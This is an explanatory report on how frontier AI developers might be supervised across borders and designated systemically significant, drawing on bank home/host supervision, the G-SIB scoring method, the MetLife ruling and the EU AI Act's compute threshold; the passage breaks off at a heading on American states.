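# Cross-border supervision and systemic-significance designation for frontier AI developers

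## What is the problem with supervising an AI developer that operates in many countries?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Only a few companies do this, and the usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Most of the leading developers are American, but people in most other countries use their products. Governments have begun to ask how to supervise these companies. The officials who can most easily question a developer's staff and read its records work in the country where it has its head office, but its mistakes could hurt people anywhere it has users.

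Regulators of banks, aircraft and medicines have dealt with this problem for decades, but the arrangements for AI are new and, so far, partly improvised. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, by Ghaffary and Eastland, reports that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter. It required the company to get US permission before any foreign national, in any country, used its Mythos 5 model or Fable 5, a similar model for wider release. Anthropic switched both models off. According to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), the order came after a government partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, reported a way around Fable's guardrails. Anthropic replied that the workarounds were "simple" and that other public models had similar ones. The department lifted the order on 30 June. Customers everywhere had lost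 and regained access to two models because of one government's decisions, and neither article mentions a foreign authority taking any part.

### Supervision and fixed rules

Supervision is continuing oversight by officials who can demand information and have discretion over how to act on it. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills takes the idea from banking. Bank supervisors read internal documents and risk assessments, interview employees at every level, review new products before launch, and order changes when they see a worrying pattern. They also decide whether to raise a concern privately, delay a launch, or take formal enforcement action.

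Under a fixed rule, by contrast, the legislature decides beforehand what a company must do, such as publish a safety policy, and an official checks whether the company did it. The company knows what is required, but nobody can use the rule to ask a question its drafters didn't foresee, and a company can prepare for a question it knows is coming. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, a LessWrong essay that builds on Wills, emphasizes that more predictable reporting makes it easier to satisfy the form of a requirement and ignore its purpose. The essay also gives an example of the staffing that continuous supervision involves. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people working exclusively on each of the eight largest bank holding companies.

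The boundary between rules and supervision is not always clear. Tarullo (2026) observes that US banking agencies have stated that supervisory guidance does not legally bind banks, but have never explained how supervision should interact with the rules, beyond general references to safety and soundness. Conti-Brown and Vanatta, in *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision*, likewise treat the conflict between bright-line rules and discretion as a foundational tension in American economic governance. Applying this kind of supervision to AI developers would raise the same conflict.

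Wills argues for borrowing it anyway because officials don't yet know enough to write good rules. AI changes quickly enough to make detailed rules obsolete, the companies know far more than the government does, and many of the worst risks are still speculative, so strict rules written today could cost a great deal and prevent little harm. Supervision would let officials build expertise and an early warning system before deciding whether to impose tighter controls.

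In his design, a statute would bar developers from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they submit to supervision. Supervised developers would send regular reports on their activities, safety measures and test results. Supervisors could ask for more information and sit in on internal meetings. At first they might do little more than spread good safety practice between companies. Faced with a serious risk, they could delay a release, require modifications or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence. They would also learn about unannounced models that companies use internally, which a rule about products on sale would not cover.

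Wills acknowledges several drawbacks of supervision. Officials may use their discretion arbitrarily or come to share the industry's views, especially when the industry pays much better. Companies may not know how to comply, the supervisor's remit may expand, and its files on several developers would attract hackers. He thinks careful design can contain these problems. His longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, argues that governments should supervise only where no other approach to regulation can meet the objective, where the objective matters more than the danger of giving officials discretion, and where supervision could work. He holds that frontier developers meet these conditions. The first is the hardest to establish because it requires ruling out every alternative.

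National borders complicate the third condition. A legislature can forbid unsupervised training on its own territory. A country where the developer only has customers can forbid it to sell there, but most of the documents, meetings and employees that make supervision useful are in other countries.

### Home and host authorities

Bank regulators distinguish between home and host supervisors. In the Basel Committee's *Consolidated supervision* (2026), guidance from the body that sets global banking standards, the home supervisor oversees a bank as a whole, and a host supervisor oversees particular parts of the bank in another country. Each should tell the other promptly about serious problems. For AI, the home authority is that of the country where a company has its base or main management. A host authority is that of any other country where the company operates or where people use its services.

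Anthropic, for example, is incorporated in Delaware and has its head office in San Francisco, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) it filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public. Its home authority is therefore American, though which agency that will be is not yet clear. IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026) adds that the company has subsidiaries and operations in the UK, the EU, Canada and Asia-Pacific.

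It is harder to establish where training takes place. IANS reports that Anthropic trains its models on Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips, but that does not show which country a given training run takes place in. The company rents a lot of computing capacity, and it has warned investors that future US export controls could limit where it or its partners build data centres. An authority whose powers depended on training within its territory could lose them if the developer changed its computing contracts.

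About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, and about 47% of its sales went through distributors such as Amazon and Google, according to a short wire item, Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). Revenue is only a rough guide to where people use a model. The distributor share matters to a host authority because a local hospital may buy Claude, Anthropic's model, from a cloud provider rather than from Anthropic.

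This is a weaker position than a host bank supervisor usually has. A foreign bank that wants to run a local subsidiary generally needs a local licence, and the host can summon the subsidiary's managers. An AI model can reach a country over the internet without any local entity behind it. As a last resort, the Basel Committee advises hosts to discourage, prohibit or attach conditions to a foreign bank's local business where supervision of its parent is inadequate or non-existent. That advice is awkward to apply to AI. Gold saw the June episode as a sign that the United States lacks a consistent regulatory framework for AI, and an analysis in Lawfare called the American approach ad hoc. A host that followed the banking guidance strictly would restrict some of the most capable models in the world and harm its own businesses.

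### Four kinds of finding

Alternatively, host authorities can use what the home authority learns. How far they can do so depends on what it has concluded. A finding here means an authority's official conclusion about a company's significance, a model's safety, an incident or a breach of duty, and the reasons for following another authority's finding differ for each.

An AI developer can be more significant in one country than in another. Bank regulators use a common worldwide method to score the largest banks, but the Basel Committee's *Information sharing and cooperation* (2026) accepts that home and host supervisors may disagree about whether a particular part of a bank is significant, and that the home supervisor may not know in detail how important that part is locally. The same would be true of a developer that has a minor share of the American market but whose model runs a small country's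 tax office. American supervisors could correctly find the developer unimportant in the United States, but that finding would be of no use to the small country's supervisors.

Safety findings should transfer more easily between countries, since the trained model can be the same in Paris as in San Francisco. If a competent team shows that a model can help an amateur break into a power company's network, a second team gains little from repeating the work, provided that both countries have the same version with the same safeguards. A verdict that the model is safe enough to release is harder to transfer because it includes a judgement about how much risk to accept. The LessWrong essay points out that AI lacks the widely agreed measures of risk that finance and nuclear power have, and treats this as a reason for flexible supervision. But without such measures, two authorities with wide discretion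 can read identical test results and reach opposite decisions in good faith. Anthropic and the US government disagreed in this way in June over how much a workaround mattered.

After an incident such as the theft of a model or a long outage, telling other countries quickly matters more than settling which regulator has authority. The question of whether those countries must accept the official account of the cause comes up later, and by then they may have little choice if only one regulator has seen the company's logs.

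A finding of breach is a conclusion that a company broke a particular law. Another country can reuse the facts behind it, but the legal conclusion carries over only as far as the two laws match. Missing an American reporting deadline, for example, does not by itself breach any duty in Japan. The case for a single finding is much stronger where several authorities apply the same statute, as in the European Union.

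### Four degrees of deference

Authorities can defer to each other to different degrees. In rising order:

1. **Exchanging information.** One authority tells another what it knows, and the second decides for itself. The Basel Committee describes the usual forms, from letters and memoranda of understanding to telephone calls, and distinguishes the information that supervisors need to authorise a bank from what they need routinely or in a crisis.
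2. **Reliance.** An authority uses another's assessment as evidence and keeps its own decision. The definition in WHO's *Covid-19 vaccines* safety manual has the relying authority "give significant weight" to the other's work while it remains independent and accountable.
3. **Mutual recognition.** Under an agreement, authorities accept each other's approvals or findings as if they were their own. The receiving authority no longer weighs the evidence case by case; it did its weighing when it judged the other authority competent.
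4. **Binding finding.** Other authorities must apply the finding, with or without a right to object first. The duty can run in one direction only, from a lead authority to all the rest.

Fields differ in how they use the terms "reliance" and "recognition". Medicines regulators often treat recognition as the fullest form of reliance. The WHO manual calls mutual recognition "full reliance", and IMDRF (2026), a forum of medical-device regulators, lists recognition among its reliance mechanisms. *A review of international initiatives on pharmaceutical regulatory reliance and recognition* (2024) separates the two. That distinction is worth keeping for AI, because governments will argue about the loss of case-by-case judgement under recognition.

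A regulator can rely heavily on another's work without crossing that line. The Basel Committee says a host bank supervisor may rely entirely on the home supervisor's work when approving a bank's internal risk model, but may refuse to do so if its own law prevents it or home supervision is ineffective. ICMRA's *Statement from Global Medicines Regulators on the Value of Regulatory Reliance* includes "sovereignty of decisions" among its principles and warns regulators against letting their own expertise lapse. WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) recommends using others' assessments where possible and focusing national effort on what no foreign authority can do, such as watching for harm in the local market.

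Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024) reached a similar position on AI in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, after convening experts to discuss legislation the UK government was then preparing. They wanted Britain to rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where it could, and to keep a power to act directly in emergencies against companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the country. They conceded that no one state can build the system of mutual assurances this approach requires.

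The June order fits none of the four degrees, because the models became unavailable without any host authority deferring. A home authority can stop a model for everyone, but if it approves one, each host can still refuse it. The argument about deference is therefore mostly about approvals, and about findings that call for action the home authority has not taken.

### Three ways of being systemic

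Supervision on the scale of the Federal Reserve's bank teams is expensive, and few would apply it to every company that trains a model. Governments therefore need a way to identify the companies that warrant it. Systemic significance is the degree to which a company's failure, outage or misconduct would harm a whole sector, economy or society. A frontier developer can be systemically significant for three separate reasons.

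Others may depend on its service. Anthropic has almost 12,000 customers that each pay it $100,000 or more a year, up from under 1,000 twelve months before, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). These figures measure spending, but dependence is determined by how quickly a customer could move to another model, and whether many customers in one sector would have to move on the same day.

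A developer's models may be able to cause wide harm regardless of how many customers it has. Anthropic at first limited Mythos to a group of key partners because the model was skilled at exploiting security weaknesses. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warned in its filing of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from AI models. Companies write such passages partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the passages are poor evidence of how likely the harm is.

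A developer's financial failure might also spread to other companies. Muppidi and Hirsch put Anthropic's contracts for computing power and other infrastructure at up to $807 billion, though it can cancel some of them. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists commitments of at least $110 billion to Amazon and about $114.5 billion to Google, which are both among Anthropic's top shareholders. If Anthropic collapsed, each would lose both a very large customer and an investment. However, Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and readily accessible investments at the end of June, and unlike a bank, it has no depositors who could rush to withdraw their money.

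These routes concern different officials. Dependence appears first in the country whose hospitals or banks use the model, so a host authority may notice it before the home authority does. The financial exposure of Amazon and Google largely concerns American officials until it affects world markets. Dangerous capabilities concern every country, including those where the developer sells nothing.

What test should an authority use to decide whether a frontier AI developer is systemically significant, when the company may qualify by some routes or in some countries but not others? And should one authority's finding about that developer bind regulators in other countries?

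## How do bank regulators decide that a bank is systemically important?

Banking has the longest-running international test of systemic significance. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 governments created in 2009 in response to the financial crisis, named the first global systemically important banks in November 2011, according to its *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025). It now revises the list every November. Banks on the list must hold extra capital, which is shareholders' money that can absorb losses. They must also have bonds and other instruments that authorities can write down or turn into shares in a crisis, and plans for handling the failure of the whole banking group, according to Portfolio.hu's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026).

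The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2021) sets out the scoring method. The score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do to the world's financial system and economy, regardless of how likely the bank is to fail. A large, cautious bank can therefore score higher than a smaller, riskier one. The Committee reasons that a bank has little incentive to consider the losses its failure would impose on others, and that expecting a government rescue encourages it to take more risk.

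### Calculating the score

Each year national supervisors collect figures from a sample of banks representing the global industry. The sample contains the world's 75 largest banks by total exposures (roughly, everything they have lent, invested or committed), the banks designated systemically important the previous year, and any others that national supervisors choose to add. Each bank reports for its whole group, including foreign subsidiaries. The figures fall into five categories, each worth 20% of the bank's score.

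| Category | Indicators, with their weight in the total | Why it matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size | Total exposures (20%) | Other banks cannot quickly replace a very large one |
| Cross-jurisdictional activity | Claims (10%) and liabilities (10%) outside the home country | Losses spread further, and winding up the bank takes more coordination |
| Interconnectedness | Assets held with other financial institutions (6.67%), debts owed to them (6.67%), securities issued (6.67%) | One firm's distress passes to others through contracts |
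| Substitutability | Client assets in custody (6.67%), payments (6.67%), underwriting (3.33%), trading volume (3.33%) | Customers may struggle to find the same service elsewhere |
| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives (6.67%), assets with no observable market price (6.67%), securities held for trading or sale (6.67%) | A complicated bank takes more time and money to wind up |

For each indicator, the Committee divides the bank's amount by the total for the whole sample and multiplies the result by 10,000. This expresses the bank's share in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so a bank with 3% of the sample's total exposures scores 300 for size. The indicators in a category combine into a category score, and the overall score is the plain average of the five:

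Overall score = 10,000 × (size + cross-jurisdictional + interconnectedness + substitutability + complexity) ÷ 5

Each term is the bank's share of the sample total in that category. Suppose a bank has 3% of the sample's size, 2% of its cross-jurisdictional activity, 2.5% of its interconnectedness, 4% of its substitutability and 1.5% of its complexity. The shares add up to 13% and average 2.6%, so the bank scores 260.

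The Committee caps the substitutability category at 500 points because it found in 2013 that the category was affecting the scores of banks dominant in payments, underwriting and custody more than intended. If the bank in the example had 12% of this category instead of 4%, it would score 420 without the cap and 280 with it. However, once a bank's share of the category passes 5%, the bank can become much harder to replace without its score rising.

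Because every score is a share, it depends on other banks' figures as well as the bank's own. The Basel Committee notes that when one bank corrects its data, the scores of all the others change. If every bank doubled in size, no score would change, although each failure would involve twice as much money. The thresholds would not compensate for this, since the Committee fixed them using figures from the end of 2012. The method is good at ranking banks against each other, but it cannot show whether banking as a whole has become more dangerous.

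### The cut-off and the surcharges

The cut-off is 130 points. Above it, the Committee sorts banks into buckets 100 points wide, and each bucket carries a capital surcharge, expressed as a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets (its assets adjusted for how risky they are). Portfolio.hu gives the surcharges and the banks in each bucket on the 2026 list:

| Bucket | Score | Surcharge | Banks on the 2026 list |
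| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | 16, including Deutsche Bank, MUFG and Wells Fargo |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | 7, including Barclays, Goldman Sachs and UBS |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, ICBC |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |

The bank with 260 points falls in the second bucket. If it had $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, it would need $15 billion of capital on top of what every bank must hold. Regulators try to keep the fifth bucket empty by setting its surcharge a full percentage point above the fourth's, which discourages banks from growing into it.

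The FSB published the latest list on 25 November 2026. It has 29 banks, the same number as in 2025, and only two changed buckets (Gandel, 2026, *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises*). BNP Paribas moved up and has until January 2028 to meet the higher capital requirement, while MUFG of Japan moved down. Membership last changed in 2023, when China's Bank of Communications joined and Credit Suisse and UniCredit left.

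Credit Suisse left the list because it had collapsed that March and been taken over by UBS in a rescue arranged by the Swiss government. The score does not predict failure, so the collapse does not count against the method, but it did show that the extra duties cannot always prevent a failure. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank the same month is a bigger problem for the method. The bank was far too small for the list, but US authorities declared a risk to the whole system so that they could protect all its depositors. They feared that depositors would run from other banks that looked similar, and a bank's share of world banking is a poor measure of that risk.

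### Judgement, and who decides

Supervisors can override the scores by adding a bank that falls below the cut-off or moving a bank to a different bucket. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2025) confirms that a bank may be in a bucket that does not match its score. The Committee expects such cases to be rare, and supervisors must support them with documented evidence about the impact of the bank's failure. They may not argue that the bank is unlikely to fail or that its home country has good arrangements for winding it up.

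The Committee requires a home supervisor to give a stronger justification for lowering its own bank's capital requirement than for raising it. The reverse applies to other authorities, so a host supervisor needs a stronger case to raise a foreign bank's requirement than to lower it. The host must also consider the views of the bank's home supervisor and other major hosts, who may already meet in a supervisory college, the standing group of authorities for one bank. The Committee says it treats them differently because it sets only minimum standards. The rule also makes it harder for a home authority to favour its own bank and for a foreign authority to penalise a competitor. Those temptations would be at least as strong with AI developers.

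The Basel Committee runs the scoring and sends recommendations to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which makes the final decisions with national authorities, in consultation with the Committee. A bank's legal duties come from national or EU law. The Basel Committee (2025) states that it has no formal supranational authority and that its decisions "have no legal force", and the FSB has no power to make law either. For example, Boursorama's *BNP Paribas maintenu sur la liste G-SIB de l'ACPR* (2026) reports that the French banking authority formally notified BNP Paribas of its status after the 2026 list came out.

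Countries can therefore depart from the common result, as the United States does. The Federal Reserve makes the largest American banks calculate a second score, which replaces substitutability with a measure of reliance on short-term market funding, and it applies whichever surcharge is higher. The second score rises as a bank grows, even if its rivals grow just as quickly, because it isn't based on shares of a current world total. *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* (Walker, 2026) reports that six US banks now face higher surcharges at home than under the Basel method, and that the gap has never been wider.

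The divergence may soon narrow. Jones Day's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul Of Capital Framework Part I* (2026) describes a March proposal by the Federal Reserve to align the surcharges more closely with actual systemic risk. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reports that by 1 December the Fed was preparing to finalise it. The common list has survived the divergence because the countries on the Committee agreed only on a minimum. The United States could accept the finding that JPMorgan is the most systemically important bank in the world and still decide for itself how much capital JPMorgan should hold.

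### Banks that matter to one country

Many banks that are not systemically important globally would still severely damage a national economy if they failed. In 2012 the Basel Committee agreed a separate set of principles for these banks, under which each country should identify its domestic systemically important banks by the harm their failure would do to its own economy. The suggested factors are size, interconnectedness, substitutability and complexity, but each country chooses its own indicators, weights and cut-off. A host authority applies its test to the local part of a foreign group and can find that part important without the home authority's agreement.

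New Zealand shows how far domestic and global assessments can differ. Its central bank has designated ANZ, ASB, BNZ and Westpac as domestic systemically important banks. Australian groups own all four, and none of those groups is on the global list. If designation relied on global scores alone, no bank in New Zealand would be designated, although most New Zealanders keep their money in one of these four.

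The European Union uses a more standardised version. National authorities score banks on four equally weighted criteria and normally designate any bank that reaches 350 points, though they can set the threshold anywhere from 275 to 425. The score is again a share, but of the national banking system instead of the world's, so a bank that is negligible globally can easily reach the threshold. A large bank can be designated both globally and domestically. BNP Paribas, for example, will have a domestic buffer of 1.75% in 2027 and 2% in 2028 alongside its global one, but only the higher of the two applies, according to Boursorama.

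The host can demand more capital from a local subsidiary because the subsidiary is a separate company with its own capital. A foreign bank's branch is legally part of the parent and has no capital of its own, so a host that wants this protection may first have to make the bank set up a subsidiary.

### How banks lower their scores

The Committee publishes the sample totals and thresholds so that banks can see how their decisions affect their scores. Banks can also use this information to avoid a surcharge without becoming less systemically important. Most indicators are measured on the last day of the financial year, so a bank can shrink just before that date and grow again afterward, a practice regulators call window dressing.

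A bank can lower its score at year-end by cancelling derivatives. The score counts their notional amount, the face value used to calculate payments, and two banks can reduce that amount with little change in their risk by cancelling contracts that largely offset each other. Suppose a bank has 335 points, just inside the third bucket, and holds 6% of the sample's privately traded derivatives. If it cuts them by 15% in December, its share falls to about 5.1%. Derivatives have a weight of 6.67%, so its score drops six points to 329, which puts it in the second bucket. If it has $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, its capital requirement falls by $5 billion.

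FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank 'window dressing'* reports that the Committee found banks making sizeable adjustments around the year-end, particularly in derivatives. The Committee's research attributed about half of the year-end contractions it observed to window dressing by banks on the global list. Some business slows down every December anyway, so counting the whole dip as evasion would exaggerate the problem. A 2021 working paper by Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik, cited in SUERF's *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?*, also examined the question.

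To remedy this, the Basel Committee (2024) proposed that banks report averages over the year instead of year-end values, so a bank would gain almost nothing by shrinking briefly. A bank that cut its derivatives by 15% for one month in twelve would lower its average by little more than 1%. The Basel Committee (2026) published final amendments on 16 October 2026, fifteen years after the first list, and opened a consultation on the rest of the method the same day.

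### The MetLife ruling

Attempts to extend designation to other financial companies have been less successful. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. The council can place a non-bank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision if the company's distress or activities could threaten the country's financial stability. It designated the insurers AIG and Prudential Financial and the lender GE Capital in 2013, and MetLife, then the largest American life insurer, in December 2014.

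The council argued that MetLife's distress could spread in two main ways. Other financial firms that had lent to MetLife or traded with it would lose money. Policyholders might also cash in their policies, which would force MetLife to sell assets so quickly that prices fell for other holders of similar assets. MetLife sued, and on 30 March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington struck down the designation.

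She gave three main reasons. First, the council had said in its 2012 guidance that it would consider how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, but with MetLife it assumed the distress and examined only the consequences, without ever admitting that it had changed its approach. Second, it had failed to estimate the losses MetLife's counterparties would suffer or show how those losses would destabilise the market. Third, it had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife, although the Supreme Court had held the year before, in a case about power-station emissions, that a regulator told to act where "appropriate" should normally pay some attention to cost.

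The government argued that Congress wanted regulators to act before a company was visibly in trouble, and that the statute required them to assess the effects of a company's distress without estimating its likelihood. Regulators had been poor at estimating that likelihood before 2008, when AIG looked sound until shortly before it needed a rescue. A cost-benefit test would also weigh definite compliance costs against the uncertain benefit of preventing a crisis that might never happen. MetLife replied that this reasoning would let the council designate almost any large company by assuming a severe enough collapse.

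The government's position on likelihood is the same one the Basel Committee takes with banks, and I think it is reasonable. The council lost on that point mainly because it had promised something different in writing. Its failure to quantify the losses is harder to excuse, since a test based only on impact needs good evidence of impact. The government appealed, but after a change of administration the two sides agreed to drop the case in January 2018, so no higher court settled the matter. By the end of that year the council had released the other three companies from designation. GE Capital had earned its release by selling most of its business, which suggests that designation can lead a company to become less systemic.

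### The end of the global insurer list

MetLife was also one of the nine global systemically important insurers that the FSB named in 2013, using a scoring method modelled on the one for banks. The FSB kept MetLife on the list in November 2016, eight months after the American court's decision. The listing had no legal effect in the United States, so the contradiction with the court's ruling changed nothing for the company, but it did not help the list's credibility.

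The 2016 list was the last. The FSB suspended the exercise when a replacement was ready and formally ended it in December 2022. The replacement is the Holistic Framework of the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, the insurance counterpart of the Basel Committee. Under it, supervisors monitor risky activities and trends across the whole industry and apply measures to any insurer in proportion to the risks it runs. They still collect data from individual large insurers, but a high score no longer leads to a designation.

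Supporters of the change pointed out that most policyholders, unlike many bank depositors, cannot withdraw their money overnight, so a run on an insurer is slower and less likely. They also argued that a list misses the danger of many medium-sized insurers selling the same assets at the same time, and that an insurer just below the cut-off has no extra duties.

AIG's near-collapse in 2008 supports both restricting risky activities across the industry and naming individual companies as systemically important. Its losses came largely from selling protection against defaults on mortgage-related debt and from lending out securities, activities that supervisors could have restricted in any company. But AIG did so much of this business that the US government committed about $182 billion to rescuing it, and a review of the whole industry might not have shown how dangerous that one company had become.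 Regulators have since resumed naming some companies, in a narrower form. FSB's *2025 List of Global Systemically Important Banks (G-SIBs)* (2025) refers to a separate release in which the FSB affirmed its use of the Holistic Framework and published a list of insurers that must meet standards for planning how their failure would be handled.

### Companies or activities?

American policy on non-banks has gone back and forth on whether to address activities before designating individual companies. In 2019 the Financial Stability Oversight Council adopted guidance that put activities first and made designating a company a last resort. In 2023, under a new administration, it dropped that order of priority and the requirement for a cost-benefit analysis. Janet Yellen, then Treasury Secretary, argued that the 2019 steps could stop the council from acting in time. In March 2026 the council voted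 unanimously to propose restoring much of the 2019 approach, as The MortgagePoint's *Treasury Council Issues Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Designations* (2026) reports.

Under the proposal, the council would designate a company only if action on activities had not dealt with the risk or could not do so. It would assess how likely the company was to fall into serious distress, and would designate it only if the expected benefits justified the costs. Before doing so, the council would tell the company or its regulators what to fix and allow time to fix it, a step that ABA Banking Journal's *FSOC proposes new guidelines for determining nonbank risks to financial stability* (2026) calls an "off-ramp". The council would also consider obstacles to economic growth when judging what threatens stability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to look first at risky practices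 across markets "rather than single out individual firms".

Regulating an activity subjects every company that does the same risky thing to the same rule, so business has less reason to move to a competitor just below a threshold. It also avoids creating an official list of companies that investors may assume the government will rescue. However, someone must have the power to regulate the activity wherever it takes place, and the council can only recommend rules to other agencies. Rules on activities also do little about a company that is dangerous because many separate functions depend on it. The off-ramp seems sensible in either approach, since a company that removes the danger has done what regulators wanted. Requiring every other option to fail first is riskier, because regulators may not learn that those options have failed until the crisis begins.

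The U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of the council's 15 July meeting records that members heard a summary of the public comments and would continue working to finalise the guidance. *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), an account of the 29 September meeting, describes other business. Whichever version of the guidance the council adopts, it could not use this power on a typical frontier AI developer, because the Dodd-Frank Act limits the power to companies that get at least 85% of their revenue from financial activities or have at least 85% of their assets in them.

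## Which rules already single out AI developers, and by what test?

The Dodd-Frank power covers only financial companies, but other laws already place extra duties on frontier AI developers or could soon do so. AI laws in the European Union, some American states and South Korea use tests based mainly on how much computing power went into training a model. Financial regulators in the EU and the UK assess how badly a supplier's failure would harm banks and insurers, and the test in the EU's law on online platforms is based on the number of users. Because the tests differ, a developer's status under one is a poor guide to its status under the others.

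### The EU's compute threshold

The EU AI Act of 2024 regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task. Every provider of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A provider whose model has "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce the danger of large-scale harm. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, cyber attacks, manipulation and loss of control over the AI as examples of such harm.

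According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model enters this category if it has "high impact capabilities", which officials are expected to judge with technical tools and benchmarks. It also enters if the Commission decides, after considering criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

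A floating-point operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers, and 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros. For a typical language model, engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold at which EU law presumes that a model has systemic risk. Training one with 300 billion parameters on the same data takes about 1.8 × 10^25 operations, so the presumption applies.

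The main attraction of this test is that a developer can apply it before a model has any users, whereas a bank supervisor cannot score a bank until it has customers. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that the model will meet it. Recital 112 of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, explains that training takes so much planning that a provider can know before training ends whether its model will meet the condition. The Commission may therefore learn of a model during training, when benchmarks can show little.

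### Rebuttal and designation

A provider can try to rebut the presumption by arguing, along with its notification, that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider has to prove this, and the classification stands if the Commission finds the arguments insufficient. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) adds that the argument must rest on what the model can do, so a developer would presumably fail if it showed only that it has few customers.

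The best argument against the presumption may be that other models have overtaken the one in question. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That standard rises with every new frontier model, while the compute threshold stays at 10^25 until the Commission changes it. A model that crossed the threshold in 2024 could be well behind the frontier two years later and still be presumed to have high-impact capabilities. The European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges a duty to adjust the threshold when technology requires it, but the text in force in July 2026 still had the original threshold.

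A fixed compute threshold catches more models every year as chips become cheaper, including many that are no longer exceptional. The bank score has the opposite weakness, since it stays the same when all banks grow at the same rate.

The Commission can also designate a model itself, either on its own initiative under the Annex XIII criteria or when it discovers a model that the provider should have notified. It can also act after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts that first met shortly before enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The panel can send an alert when it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, but the Commission decides whether to designate the model.

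A provider whose model the Commission has designated on the Annex XIII criteria can ask for a reassessment after six months. It must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months to ask again.

Article 51 refers to impact as well as capabilities, so this second route could, on its face, cover a model that much of the European economy depends on, even if the model falls below the compute threshold. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) doubt this in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. They accept that the Annex XIII criteria go beyond compute, but argue that these criteria remain tied to a definition of systemic risk that covers only the most advanced models. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines likewise describe systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models.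 Until the Commission designates a model for its impact, nobody can be sure how much the economy's dependence on a model counts towards designation.

One classification covers the whole EU, because the Act applies directly in all 27 member states and makes the Commission the supervisor of general-purpose models. A developer therefore does not have to argue its case separately in each country. For banks, by contrast, each member state does its own scoring to decide which are domestically systemically important.

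### What the Commission has made public

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. As of early December 2026, no official list, designation or successful rebuttal appears to be public. The Commission's statement on the start of enforcement named no model. Its AI Office, which can investigate the providers of such models, sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, but the Commission did not identify the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible Commission vice-president, confirmed only that they included developers of some of the most advanced models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

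Some models almost certainly have the status anyway, because a model that meets the capability condition gets it by law, without any decision from the Commission. The provider's extra duties begin at that point. But there is no public finding, so a regulator in Brazil or Japan that wanted to rely on the EU's classification could not look up which models it covers or learn what evidence the Commission would accept in a rebuttal. The FSB, by comparison, publishes its list of global banks.

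Hacker and colleagues also object to the test itself. They point out that research on financial crises treats systemic risk as a product of connections between institutions, while the AI Act locates it in the properties of a single model. A compute threshold can therefore miss a small system deep inside critical infrastructure and catch a large one that hardly anybody uses. They also see no reason why large-scale discrimination or false information should count as systemic only when it comes from the most advanced models.

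The objection is strong if the aim is to find the companies whose outage would do the most damage, but weaker if the aim is to find dangerous capabilities. A model that can help an amateur design a weapon is a concern even if it has one customer, and its training compute gives officials an early, if crude, reason to examine it. Even for this use, Hacker and colleagues report that advances in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and in computing efficiency have weakened the link between training compute and capability. A developer may reach the same capability next year with a fraction of the operations.

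### American states: compute and revenue

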